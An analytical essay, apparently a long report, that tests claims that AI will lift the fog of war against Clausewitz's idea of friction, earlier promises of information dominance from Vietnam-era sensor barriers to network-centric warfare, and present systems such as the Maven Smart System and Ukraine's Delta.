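# Will AI lift the fog of war? The forecast judged against earlier promises of information dominance

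## What fog and friction mean, and what lifting the fog would require

The fog of war is uncertainty about where forces are, what they are doing and what they intend. Commanders have always tried to reduce it, first with scouts and spies and later with aircraft, radar and satellites. Officials, commanders and companies now say that artificial intelligence will reduce it so much that one side will see a battlefield clearly enough to win decisively. The Global Democracy Coalition's *The Fog of AI War* notes that people have hoped for two centuries that some military invention would lift the fog, and that many expected AI to finally do so. Atherton (2021), in *Twilight Grotesques, Aftermath Innocents*, quotes a promotional video for a computerised rifle sight made by the Israeli arms company Elbit: "We can lift the fog of war to know what lies ahead."

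American planners made much the same forecast in the 1990s, and the wars in the Gulf, Iraq and Afghanistan tested it. Whether it is sounder this time matters even to people who will never go near a battlefield, because a government that believes it will see everything has reason to expect a short war with few mistakes. If it is wrong, it may start a war it would otherwise have avoided, and the people who live where the war is fought suffer when an army acts confidently on false information.

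The present forecast depends mostly on two kinds of AI. Detection programs, trained on many labelled images, mark objects in photographs or video that resemble targets such as tanks or missile launchers, and score each match. Language models, trained on vast amounts of text, can summarize thousands of reports or answer questions about them.

### Friction

Fog is one part of what the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) named friction, which is everything that makes action in war harder than it is on paper. Officers still quote his unfinished book *On War*, which his widow published after his death. In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, the American defence analyst Barry Watts (2004) traces Clausewitz's first use of the word to a letter of 29 September 1806 to his future wife, Marie von Brühl. The Prussian army was about to fight Napoleon with three commanders-in-chief and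 two chiefs of staff, and Clausewitz complained that his mentor, Gerhard von Scharnhorst, was "paralyzed by constant friction with the opinions of others". Within three weeks the French had beaten that army at Jena and Auerstädt. Friction in this first sense came from divided command rather than missing information, so a better view of the French would not have removed it.

Clausewitz then expanded the idea, and by 1811 he was telling students at the Berlin war college that chance was also a source of friction. In April 1812, in an essay for the Prussian crown prince, whom he tutored, he listed eight sources: too little knowledge of the enemy; rumour; uncertainty about one's own strength and position; troops' tendency to exaggerate their difficulties; the difference between what one expected and what one finds; an army that is never as strong as it looks on paper; the difficulty of keeping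 it supplied; and the temptation to abandon a good plan once one sees the battlefield. Three of these are clearly about information, and one or two others partly are. The rest would trouble even a commander with perfect information.

*On War* explains the mature idea of friction through a traveller who expects to cover two easy stages before night. He finds no fresh horses at the next-to-last station, then meets bad roads and hills in the dark, and in the end is glad of a miserable bed. *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (Garard, 2023) moves the example to an airport. The incoming plane is late, the gate changes, and a repair takes time. By then the crew has used up its permitted hours, so the airline cancels the flight. No step in either journey is hard. Clausewitz wrote, in J. J. Graham's 1873 translation, "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult". A battalion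 looks like a single object on a plan, but it consists of several hundred men, any one of whom can delay it, and rain can turn its three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

War adds sources of friction that travellers do not meet.

- **Danger.** Clausewitz walks a novice towards the guns, from the general's hill to the infantry line, and remarks that under fire the light of reason does not travel as it does in the study.
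- **Exertion.** Cold, hungry and exhausted people judge badly, and a commander can't calculate in advance how much effort an army has in it.
- **Uncertain information.** Most reports in war are false, Clausewitz thought, and fear multiplies the false ones. Several bad reports may also seem to confirm each other.
- **Chance.** Mist stops a battery from firing at the right moment, or a message from reaching the general. Clausewitz did not think of chance only as a nuisance: *Shadows of Uncertainty* (2010), a study of the subject, stresses that in his account it can open opportunities as well as wreck plans.
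- **An opponent who reacts.** The enemy has a will of its own and changes what it does in answer to what is done to it, so a plan alters the situation it was made for.

Watts, reading across the whole of *On War*, adds three more sources of friction: resistance inside one's own forces, the physical and political limits on using force, and a mismatch between the ends of a war and the means chosen for it. He concedes that critics find the concept too broad to be precise, but defends it as Clausewitz's bridge between war in the abstract and war in reality. That breadth is a problem for any forecast about technology, because the claim that AI will reduce friction is close to untestable until the speaker says which source of friction, and for whom. Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, expects new sensors, networks and autonomous machines to amplify some kinds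 of friction while appearing to reduce others, and perhaps to introduce new kinds. If that is right, a measured fall in one source is weak evidence that total friction has fallen.

Clausewitz was arguing against people who thought calculation could remove uncertainty from war. Henry Lloyd, a soldier and writer of the previous generation, held that a general who mastered the data on terrain, march tables and supply could begin operations with mathematical precision and might never need to fight. Dietrich von Bülow claimed in 1804 that success depended largely on the angle formed by lines drawn from the two ends of an army's base to its objective. If the angle was ninety degrees or more, he thought victory was about as certain as one could reasonably expect. Clausewitz thought only the habit of war could reduce friction, with realistic exercises as a weak substitute, though an exceptional commander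 could overcome much of it. He did not list better information as a remedy, but he was writing about couriers and spies and could not have considered satellites.

### Where the phrase comes from

Commentators usually credit "the fog of war" to Clausewitz. Van der Hoeven (2024), in *Fog of war*, a column in a Dutch military journal, searched his works and found neither *Nebel des Krieges* nor *Kriegsnebel*, the German phrases for it. In the nearest passage, Clausewitz writes that three quarters of the things on which action in war depends lie in a *Nebel* of greater or lesser uncertainty. Graham translated this as "clouds" in 1873, and "fog" arrived with Michael Howard and Peter Paret's translation of 1976, long after the phrase was in common use. Graham does use the word "fog" elsewhere, contrary to Van der Hoeven's claim, both for the weather and in a passage where commanders plan in a twilight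 that, like fog or moonshine, makes things look larger and stranger than they are. Atherton counts four mentions of fog in *On War* and takes the twilight passage to be the only one close to the modern sense. Clausewitz therefore had the idea and a few images for it, but he built his theory on the concept of friction.

The phrase "fog of war" appears in an 1836 poem by McDonald Clarke about the battle of Bunker Hill. A British colonel, Lonsdale Hale, made it a military term with a lecture at the garrison town of Aldershot on 24 March 1896. Van der Hoeven traces the image to the black-powder smoke that hid nineteenth-century battlefields. Hale meant commanders' frequent ignorance of the real strength and position of both enemies and friends. Van der Hoeven discovered that Hale was also the military correspondent of *The Times*, whose reports kept using the phrase. In newspapers it came to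 cover the ignorance of the public at home as well. On the first day of the Somme in 1916, British correspondents watched from a ridge that the army's intelligence chief had picked for them. They saw mostly smoke and dust, and wrote cheerful reports of ground gained on a day when nearly 60,000 British soldiers were killed or wounded. One of them, William Beach Thomas, concluded a year later that all the new means of communication "could scarcely penetrate the fog of war".

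Hale includes friendly forces, a point that is easy to overlook. Watts mentions that when the Israelis first used remotely piloted aircraft in battle, the main benefit turned out to be keeping track of their own forces. A large part of any commander's fog is about friendly forces, who are not trying to hide.

### Four meanings of "seeing the battlefield"

People who promise to lift the fog tend to confuse four things: having data, having situational awareness, understanding intentions, and having good options. These match four steps in the argument that AI will win wars. A side has to see what matters, sort it into a true and timely picture, understand what the picture means, and then win because of it. An army can succeed at one step and fail at the next.

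Data are raw inputs such as images, radar returns, intercepted calls and patrol reports. Having more data does not necessarily reduce the fog. Clausewitz described a commander who keeps learning new facts during a campaign. None is enough to overturn his plan, but each makes him hesitate, so his uncertainty grows along with his knowledge.

Situational awareness is knowing where the participants are, what they are doing and where they will be next. It requires collecting data, discarding most of it, and matching the rest to real objects before those objects move. Even a complete picture of this kind may not show who the people are or what they want.

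The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows that hours of excellent video can accompany a complete mistake about what a person is doing. As Atherton recounts it, the US military watched a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours through the cameras of as many as six Reaper drones. They saw where the car went, where it stopped, and that it took on passengers and cargo. But they misread a residence as a safe house of the local branch of Islamic State, and everything the car did afterwards seemed to fit. The missile killed ten civilians, up to seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an engineer who had worked for an American nutrition charity for fourteen years. Atherton concludes that no amount of technology will fix the uncertainty of war, but one strike can't establish that, or how often such mistakes happen. The rate is also hard to find out. Atherton observes that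 this error surfaced because the strike hit a city full of cameras and reporters, while much of the air war in Afghanistan took place far from both.

The fourth thing, having good options, is the easiest to forget. Air combat, which supplies much of Watts's evidence, shows why it matters. A pilot who sees a missile a moment before it hits knows where it is, where it will be next and what the enemy intends. The fog has lifted for this pilot, but the knowledge is useless because every manoeuvre that would have helped needed to begin earlier. Watts proposes, as a working hypothesis, that a technological advantage in war works by giving the side that has it more options, leaving the opponent with fewer, or both. On that view, a clearer picture helps only if it arrives while the army can still act on it and has the fuel, shells and people to do so.

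### Relative advantage

Each side in a war faces its own fog and friction. The relative advantage is the difference between the amounts the sides face, and it can change quite differently from either amount.

Suppose two armies have a hundred vehicles each. The first can locate sixty of the enemy's vehicles and the second can locate forty, so the first leads by twenty. Both then buy better drones, and now the first can locate ninety and the second seventy. Each commander sees far more than before, but the first army's lead is still twenty. If both buy more and can each locate ninety-five, almost no vehicle can hide and the first army has lost its lead.

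Watts argues that the difference in friction between the two sides matters more than the total. His example is a data link that let a group of American fighter pilots see one another's information and targets, which gave them a large edge over similar aircraft without it. If their opponents had had a comparable link, both sides would have been better off than before, but the remaining edge would have come from differences between the pilots. A side can also win despite a lot of friction if its opponent has more. Watts judges that the winners of the 1991 Gulf War met about as much friction as the Germans did in conquering France in 1940, and both won quickly.

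An army can widen the gap by reducing its own friction or by increasing the enemy's, and theorists disagree about the second. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and theorist, complained in the margins of his copy of *On War* that Clausewitz thought only of overcoming his own friction and never of magnifying the enemy's. Garard imagines Clausewitz replying that a commander who cannot be certain of his own army can hardly know the enemy's well enough to disorder it on purpose. She also holds that friction is a condition of fighting, not something one side can inflict on the other, although an adversary can create situations that bring on more of it. Jamming, decoys and deception all create such situations, and nobody doubts that armies use them. The practical disagreement is therefore about how reliably a commander can predict their effect, and whether further effort is better spent on reducing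 one's own friction or increasing the enemy's.

### Three claims of different strength

The forecast about AI comes in a strong, a middle and a modest version.

The strong claim is that fog will be all but removed. Watts quotes American officers of the 1990s who expected future commanders to "see and understand everything on a battlefield". Confirming the claim would require a war against a capable enemy who was trying to hide, and records from both sides showing that the better-equipped army had known at the time nearly everything important: where the enemy was, what it was about to do, and which of the army's own strikes had hit their intended targets. Repeated serious surprises, or repeated strikes on misidentified targets, would refute it if the systems were present and working. A single lapse would not, since "all but" leaves some room. The claim covers intentions as well as positions,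 so evidence that an army found more tanks supports only part of it.

The middle claim is that one side's fog will decrease enough to be decisive. Because this claim is about relative advantage, it could be true even in a war full of confusion. The best confirmation would be a better-informed side that beat an opponent of similar size, equipment and training, and kept winning after the opponent had time to adapt. The claim would fail if sides with a much clearer picture kept ending up in stalemate or defeat, or if their lead kept vanishing as soon as the enemy copied the technology or learned to hide from it. It is hard to test because the army with the best sensors usually also has the best aircraft and the best-trained people, and often a weak enemy. Watts remarks that the Iraqis, the Taliban and al-Qaeda were not first-rate military opponents. The claim also needs a clear definition of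 "decisive", since success in major combat may not achieve a war's aims. In July 2004, more than a year after major combat in Iraq had ended, Watts thought it far from clear that the United States would achieve its aims there.

The modest claim is that software will help staffs do some tasks faster or better. An ordinary trial is enough to test this. Two comparable staffs, one with the software and one without, work through the same imagery or reports, and the trial compares their errors and the time they take, including time spent checking the software's work. If the gain disappears once checking is counted, or if the staff with the software is faster but picks more wrong targets, the claim fails for that task, though it may hold for others.

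Evidence for the modest claim is by far the easiest to collect, and people often use it to support the other two. But evidence that a staff processes targets twice as fast does not show that the targets were real, that striking them affected what the enemy could do, or that the enemy had not become just as quick in the meantime. Each of those points needs its own evidence.

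## What was promised before AI, from 1969 to 2003

General William Westmoreland commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968. His troops had plenty of firepower and helicopters but struggled to find opponents who slipped into the jungle, across borders or underground, and who too often decided when a battle began. In October 1969, by then the Army's chief of staff, he told a meeting of the Army's supporters that machines would change this. A newsletter reprinted the speech the next month as *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*. He predicted that on the future battlefield "enemy forces will be located, tracked, and targeted almost instantaneously" using data links, computers and automated fire control. Surveillance would run 24 hours a day, and the first shot would almost always kill. He said this was no more than ten years away if industry and the universities helped.

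This promise is the strong claim as applied to the enemy's position, but it does not cover the enemy's intentions. Westmoreland still wanted skilled soldiers, and mobile troops to herd the enemy into a good target, but he thought large forces would matter less for pinning an enemy down once sensors could track it continuously. He knew people would object that infantry still bore the brunt of the fighting in Vietnam. He answered that only a few visionaries had seen the future in the slow, clumsy tanks of the First World War, and they had been right. This is weak evidence, because anyone can find an invention that rewarded its early believers, and the ones that disappointed them are easily forgotten.

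### The barrier on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

Part of the automated battlefield already existed when Westmoreland spoke. North Vietnam sent men and supplies to the war in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of roads and footpaths through Laos. In *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier*, Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues (1966) proposed obstructing the trail with sensors, mines and aircraft. They wrote for the Jasons, a group of university scientists whom Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had asked for help after he lost faith in bombing the North.

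To stop people on foot, the scientists proposed scattering small mines over the equivalent of a strip 100 kilometres long and 5 wide. Microphones would pick up the explosion when someone stepped on one, patrol aircraft would monitor the microphones day and night, and strike aircraft would bomb the area and drop more mines. Along the roads, microphones placed every mile or so would detect trucks. The scientists estimated that the barrier would use 20 million mines, 10,000 cluster bombs and 1,600 sensors a month and cost about $800 million a year to run. They thought it might be ready about a year after the government approved it.

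They were much more careful than Westmoreland. They warned that the North Vietnamese might find countermeasures within months, so the barrier was worth building only as the first stage of a system that engineers kept improving. They expected the enemy to sweep the mines, fool the sensors and lure aircraft into ambushes. They also thought it would be hard to tell whether the barrier worked, because estimates of the traffic were shaky and supplies already on the way would mask any effect for some time. They offered a conditional version of the middle claim, that the barrier might reduce the flow enough to bring down the scale of the fighting if its designers stayed ahead of the enemy.

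McNamara told President Lyndon Johnson in October 1966 that the system would cost about $1 billion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed it. So did Westmoreland, who called it "a noble idea" but "highly theoretical", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). The Marines began a fenced section just south of the line between the two Vietnams. In 1968 its sensors went to the besieged Marine base at Khe Sanh, where even the Marines, who disliked the barrier, agreed that the sensors tracked the enemy well. A later defense secretary, Melvin Laird, cancelled the fenced section in March 1969.

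The part in Laos survived under the name Igloo White. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*, Washington did not allow large numbers of American ground troops into neutral Laos, so the Air Force relied on electronics there from late 1967. Aircraft dropped some 20,000 sensors along the trail, mostly microphones and spikes that detected ground vibrations. Other aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where two of the most powerful computers then available matched each alarm to a map. Analysts worked out a convoy's speed and direction, and strike aircraft might arrive within five minutes. In 1971 an Air Force officer told a journalist that the enemy used to have darkness and the trees on his side, but "now he has nothing."

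Analysts struggled to tell trucks and people from wind, thunder and frogs in the signals from sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. The North Vietnamese drove animals up the trail to set off false alarms, and hung buckets of urine in the trees to confuse sensors that sniffed for people. Even at the height of the bombing they built a mile or two of new road a day, and the Americans did not know about some entire routes. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks came down the whole trail into South Vietnam without the system detecting them.

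The Americans also could not agree on how many trucks they had destroyed or damaged, and their estimates for the dry season of 1970–71 differed by a factor of four. The Air Force's headquarters in Saigon counted 20,000. Senate staff reported that most officials discounted this figure by about 30 per cent, which leaves 14,000, and that the full count exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency adopted a formula that discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent, which leaves 5,000. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported, which makes them more plausible but does not prove them. The published figures do not separate trucks found by sensors from trucks found in other ways.

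In *The War against Trucks*, Nalty (2005) concluded that the bombing campaigns built around the sensors did no more than inconvenience the enemy. He blamed the jungle, the resilience of the North Vietnamese, the limits of the technology and American ignorance of the trail. The book is an official Air Force history, and the office that produced it had no obvious reason to play down the service's achievements, so his conclusion carries some weight. It is strong evidence against the officer's 1971 boast but much weaker evidence against Deitchman and colleagues, who had predicted most of the problems.

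### Owens and the system of systems

In the mid-1990s Admiral William Owens, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, revived the forecast. By then much better machines were available, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and an American-led coalition had quickly beaten Iraq in 1991. Owens made his case in the introduction to *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge*, a book that Libicki and Johnson (1995) edited for the National Defense University. Planners used the title phrase to mean knowing far more than any enemy about everything of military significance in an area.

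Owens sorted hardware that the Pentagon had already bought or budgeted for into three groups. The first was sensors, such as radar aircraft and drones, and the means of tracking America's own forces. The second was command, control, communications and computers, which would turn the sensors' output into an understanding of events and pass it to the troops. The third was precision force, which included guided missiles and bombs but also any unit that could act quickly and accurately. He called the combination a "system of systems" and complained that Pentagon planners missed what the programs would do together because they examined them one at a time.

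Owens expected the gains to come from connecting sensors, processing and precision force. Connecting sensors to processing would produce dominant battlespace knowledge, which ranged from recognizing targets automatically to knowing the enemy's plan. Connecting processing to precision force would produce what he called "near perfect" mission allocation, with commanders giving each task to the unit best able to do it. Connecting precision force back to the sensors would let commanders see the results of a strike much sooner than before and use them to choose the next one. After a few rounds, American forces would be acting faster than the enemy could make decisions, and the enemy would be losing the ability to act at all.

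Owens called the transition inevitable and said the Pentagon could complete it "early in the next century", years or perhaps decades before any other country, if it decided to move faster. His forecast was also an argument about how to spend a defence budget that, as Johnson noted in the same book, had shrunk by 35 per cent in a decade. Owens therefore had a reason to describe the gain as large and near, though that doesn't make the forecast wrong.

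### The argument in four steps

Without the hardware, Owens's case is the argument in four steps, with a promise attached to each:

1. Seeing. Sensors will detect what matters in the area of the fighting, including one's own forces, in any weather and as it happens.
2. Sorting. Computers and networks will turn those detections into a true picture, and deliver it to the people who need it before it goes out of date.
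3. Understanding. Commanders will know what the picture means, including what the enemy is trying to do.
4. Winning. Armed with that understanding, their forces will act so quickly and accurately that they beat an enemy who lacks it.

Owens assigned three groups of equipment to these four steps, with one group handling both sorting and understanding. He wrote of technologies that "translate" awareness into understanding, as though working out an enemy's purpose were just more of the processing that identifies a tank. Lieutenant General Ervin Rokke, the university's president, was more careful in the book's foreword. He thought American forces might come to see "almost everything worth seeing", but asked how they would understand what they saw and act on it decisively. He said there was not yet a definitive answer about what such knowledge would change. The drone crews behind the Kabul strike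 could see the scene and sort much of what they saw, but they still misunderstood it.

Each step needs the ones before it. If each succeeds four times in five when the previous one has succeeded, the whole chain succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of the time, or about 41 per cent. The number is only an illustration, because real steps can partly succeed and an army can win with a partial picture. But it explains how every part of the system could look impressive in a trial while the whole disappointed. In Owens's loop, the results of each strike also feed the next picture. If an analyst wrongly records a missile launcher as destroyed, it disappears from the map but can still fire.

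### Owens's replies to his critics

Owens answered what he thought were the five most serious criticisms, and his answers show how much he was really promising.

Some critics said that opponents would fight back, as the Vietnamese had. Owens agreed that any enemy would try to counter the system, but said it would not necessarily succeed. He argued that the German blitzkrieg, American amphibious warfare and nuclear weapons had each given their pioneers an advantage for a time, and that even a temporary advantage was worth having. He added that the new technology would help Americans learn and adapt faster than their opponents, but here he assumed much of what he needed to show. The North Vietnamese had adapted to Igloo White with buckets, animals and shovels.

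Others feared that so much dependence on computers would give the enemy a single weakness to attack. Owens replied that the designers were looking for flaws before anyone else could find them, as the Navy did to protect its missile submarines. He said that fibre-optic cable was harder to tap than older lines, and that the system had enough spare parts and parallel routes to degrade slowly instead of collapsing. He admitted that this was "faint praise", because nobody wants the system to degrade at all.

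A more awkward criticism was that the system suited only a repeat of the Gulf War, fought in open desert against an incompetent enemy who gave the Americans months to prepare. Owens conceded that forces might be easier to find in a desert than in Mogadishu or under thick jungle, but he argued that this was no reason to stop looking and asked what other approach would do better. That is a reasonable case for buying sensors, but it doesn't show that they would give the same dominance in a city, which is what the critics had disputed.

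Critics also objected that the vision ignored fog and friction. "Of course they are correct", Owens wrote of those who called war chaotic and ambiguous. Americans would never understand a battlefield perfectly, their weapons would sometimes fail, and their troops would make mistakes. The system "does not promise perfection", he wrote, but it would reduce fog and friction for American forces enough to give them "a radically better edge" over any opponent, at least while they had the system and the opponent did not. He thought analysts could test much of this by measuring things like target recognition and weapon accuracy, but said they had a lot more work to do before anyone could call it right or wrong.

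This is an unusually precise version of the middle claim, and it guarantees the advantage only until an opponent builds something similar. Some of Owens's other phrases, such as "everything of military significance" and "near perfect", lean towards the strong claim, but he retreated to the middle one when critics pressed him.

The remaining objection was that the American military was not broken and didn't need fixing. Neither this objection nor Owens's reply concerned whether the system would work. Owens thought most people in the Pentagon already agreed on the direction and disagreed about the speed. He argued that little extra effort was needed because most of the programs had funding, although some money might have to move between them. In return, he expected the United States to keep its military superiority and have something to offer its allies.

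### Bolder and more cautious versions, 1996 to 2003

Other officers quickly took up the idea. In 1995 the defense secretary set up a small study group of officers with prospects of high command, and the six members of its first class published their conclusions as *Knowledge-Based Warfare*. Casper, Halter and colleagues (1996) expected that within 15 to 20 years (2011 to 2016) American forces could rely less on wearing down an enemy's army and more on precisely chosen effects, such as cutting its power or communications. They wanted a digital map of the world accurate to one metre, so that computers could automatically combine reports from different sensors. With dominant knowledge and simultaneous strikes on every key target, they wrote, the United States would be able to "bring a sophisticated industrialized society to its knees in short order". They expected this ability to deter most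 large wars, so the United States could keep a smaller army.

That is the most ambitious version of the middle claim, but most of the evidence offered for it was more modest. Casper and colleagues cited findings that guided bombs in the Gulf War had been up to a hundred times as effective as the unguided bombs of Vietnam. They also described planning software that the Army used to set up a staging base in Hungary for its Bosnian mission. The standard called for space for 10,000 soldiers, but the software calculated that there would never be more than 6,000, so the Army saved on meals, water and beds. "Just imagine the compounding effects", they wrote, if such systems were everywhere. The Hungarian case is good support for the modest claim, but the Army was counting its own soldiers, and nobody was trying to hide them or lie about their number.

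In the same year General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, issued *Joint Vision 2010*, which made the idea official guidance for all the services. Its central term was information superiority, the ability to collect, process and pass on a steady flow of information while preventing the enemy from doing so. American forces would use it to dominate in every kind of operation. *Joint Vision 2010* added that better awareness would not eliminate the fog of war, so it does not go beyond the middle claim.

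Two defence analysts outside the government, Harlan Ullman and James Wade, were less restrained. Their book *Shock and Awe*, also from 1996, proposed overwhelming an enemy's will so quickly and completely that the enemy would stop resisting. Its requirements included near-total or even absolute knowledge of oneself, the enemy and the surroundings. Ullman and Wade came closest of all these authors to the strong claim, because they included understanding as well as location. But listing absolute knowledge as a requirement does not show that a force could achieve it.

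In a January 1998 magazine article, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, who worked on the staff of the Joint Chiefs, gave the idea its most influential name, network-centric warfare. Garstka developed it with Alberts and Stein in the book *Network Centric Warfare*, which defined it as a way of fighting that increases combat power by linking sensors, decision makers and "shooters", the people and weapons that fire. Instead of firing mostly at what its own sensors can find, a ship or aircraft can then fire at something that a different ship or aircraft has found. If everyone also shares the same picture, units can partly coordinate themselves without waiting for orders, which the book calls self-synchronization.

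Much of the argument came from business, where companies had gained on their competitors by connecting their shops, suppliers and warehouses. Alberts and colleagues also borrowed Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb from the computer industry that a network's value grows roughly with the square of the number of members. A network of n members has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so ten units have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. But an army gains from a connection only if it carries true and useful information, and a bigger network also spreads false reports further.

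Their best precedent was the Battle of Britain in 1940. Radar showed the British where German aircraft were, and a reorganized command system got fighters to the right place in time. The two air forces were broadly comparable, so the battle tests the middle claim much better than a war against a weak opponent would. It also supports the book's argument that technology achieves little without new organization.

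Alberts and colleagues called network-centric warfare more a state of mind than a concrete reality and denied that they or anyone else were experts in it. They wrote that nobody knew whether it would make American forces more or less vulnerable, and that the real book on the subject was decades away. They believed it had already helped in Bosnia, but admitted that American sensors were not designed for operations short of full-scale war. Their definition fits the middle claim, but their early results supported only the modest one. Sun Microsystems and the data-storage firm EMC, which had products to sell to a military that wanted networks, had copies of their book reprinted under the companies' own names.

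By 2000 some planners were assuming that the first step would succeed. *The Strategic Meeting Engagement* (Blackwell 2000) described an imaginary war in 2025 against a well-armed Iran. It was written for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition. Armies normally advance until they run into the enemy, a stage known as movement to contact. Blackwell thought this stage would become unnecessary because American commanders would already know where the enemy was. Troops could fly straight from the United States into battle, more than 8,000 miles away in the hardest cases, and win hundreds of small fights at points chosen in advance. The plan depends on this strong claim about location, because troops who land beside an armoured force that nobody had spotted are in serious trouble. Blackwell did want experiments in which an opposing force tried to delay,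 disrupt and deceive the Americans, and he warned that such a transformation would take a decade or more.

Owens, who had retired from the Navy, published *Lifting the Fog of War* the same year with the journalist Ed Offley. In 1995 he had promised to reduce fog and had told his critics that they were right about chaos. He now argued that technology could let American forces lift the fog, and that the revolution under way challenged the old sayings about fog and friction. He presented this as a possibility, and much of the book attacks the Pentagon for not making the necessary changes. Still, he had moved most of the way from the middle claim to the strong one before the United States had fought a war with the completed system.

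The Joint Chiefs moved the other way in *Joint Vision 2020*, which General Henry Shelton issued in 2000 to succeed Shalikashvili's document. It kept the idea of information superiority but conceded that the fundamental sources of friction cannot be eliminated. American forces would instead try to ensure that their opponents suffered more friction than they did. This is close to the view Watts defended and to what Owens himself had said five years earlier.

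The bolder wording, "shock and awe", reached the public in March 2003, when officials and reporters used it to describe the American bombing of Baghdad. By then the Army was designing its Future Combat Systems, a family of light vehicles whose crews would depend on information instead of thick armour. H. R. McMaster, an Army officer who had fought in the Gulf War, was already arguing against the belief that future wars would involve almost no uncertainty.

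## What is now claimed for AI, and what the systems do

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that the opening attack on Iran had been nearly "double the scale" of shock and awe in 2003. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported the remark in a story about his command's use of AI to manage its data. The best-known of the command's AI tools is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. The fullest public account of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, which draws on demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. Most of the detail therefore comes from people who sell or run Maven, and they are probably more reliable about what the software does than about how well it works.

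### How Maven works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. As the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Stanley (2026) told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that analysts often spent sixteen-hour days looking for small anomalies in the footage. Satellites made the problem worse. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Google helped build the first detection software but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over.

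Better detection didn't help much at first, Stanley writes, because analysts still had to work across eight disconnected screens. The Maven Smart System puts the whole job on one screen:

1. Collecting. Maven takes in drone video, satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and documents. Cooper's command was using 179 separate sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown a lot.
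2. Detecting. Detection programs draw a yellow box around each possible target in the images. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label.
3. Combining. The software puts these detections on a single map with the other intelligence, friendly forces and the civilian population. Analysts used to collect some of this as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said they spent 97 per cent of their time getting the data together.
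4. Matching. When the user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, using constraints such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. Ordering. A person chooses one of the options, orders the strike on the same screen, and watches the result through the same sensors.

The last step closes the loop that Owens wanted in 1995.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because people still check the software's labels. Whether this holds depends on how long they have for each label, and CSIS gives no error rates. The check also covers only what the software has marked. If the software misses a missile launcher, a busy analyst has little reason to search that part of the image.

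### Where language models enter

Palantir connects language models to Maven through a layer it calls the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can ask questions about documents they upload, or build assistants that draw on their command's data. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, an assistant received detections from drone sensors and recommended what to do next. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's technology chief at the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the US government, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends.

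Batir's last point extends Maven's role from sorting to understanding, where its output is much harder to check. An analyst can check a yellow box against the image beneath it, but has nothing comparable for checking a claim about an enemy's intentions. Grossman and Goldman (2026) point out in *From Data to Victory*, published in *Joint Force Quarterly*, that a language model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. They think these models became good at writing computer code partly because examples are plentiful and anyone can test whether a program runs. There is far less good data on war.

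Some uses are much duller and probably safer. Maven, for example, includes a searchable library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, a process CSIS calls notoriously slow.

Anthropic's model Claude has supplied Maven's language abilities, and replacing it has been difficult. In early 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms allowing "any lawful use" of Claude and kept its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and, Fortune (2026) reported, ended its $200 million contract. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch to another. By mid-2026, according to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed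 to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS could not tell which of them, if any, would replace Claude in Maven. The dispute, which coincided with a war, was friction in Clausewitz's earliest sense, a quarrel among people on the same side.

### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine's counterpart to Maven is Delta, which began as a volunteer project and now belongs to the Defence Ministry. It grew out of the needs of units at the front, whereas Maven spread from large headquarters. Delta follows much the same steps as Maven. It takes in drone video, satellite images, sensor readings and soldiers' reports, and detection software marks vehicles in the video. The results appear on a shared map that troops can open on a tablet or laptop. Troops can also use Delta to pass targets to one another and plan drone flights, and people decide what to attack.

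Ukraine also uses Palantir's software. Its forces had begun using it to analyse intelligence and plan operations by 2024, according to a *Time* report cited in The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Palantir benefits too. After meeting its chief executive, Alex Karp, in May 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that partners could train their models on real data from a modern war. One Ukrainian nonprofit has collected more than 2 million hours of drone footage since 2022, according to the Fox News opinion piece *AI is making huge changes in how wars are fought*.

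Neither Delta nor Palantir's software yet does everything Ukraine wants. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's AI centre, told Reuters that the goal is a single system that recommends decisions at every level, from frontline units to the high command. Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, reported that the armed forces already use AI to help plan operations, analyse Russian missile attacks and fly drones at targets, but pilots still fly most of the drones.

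### How far the systems have spread

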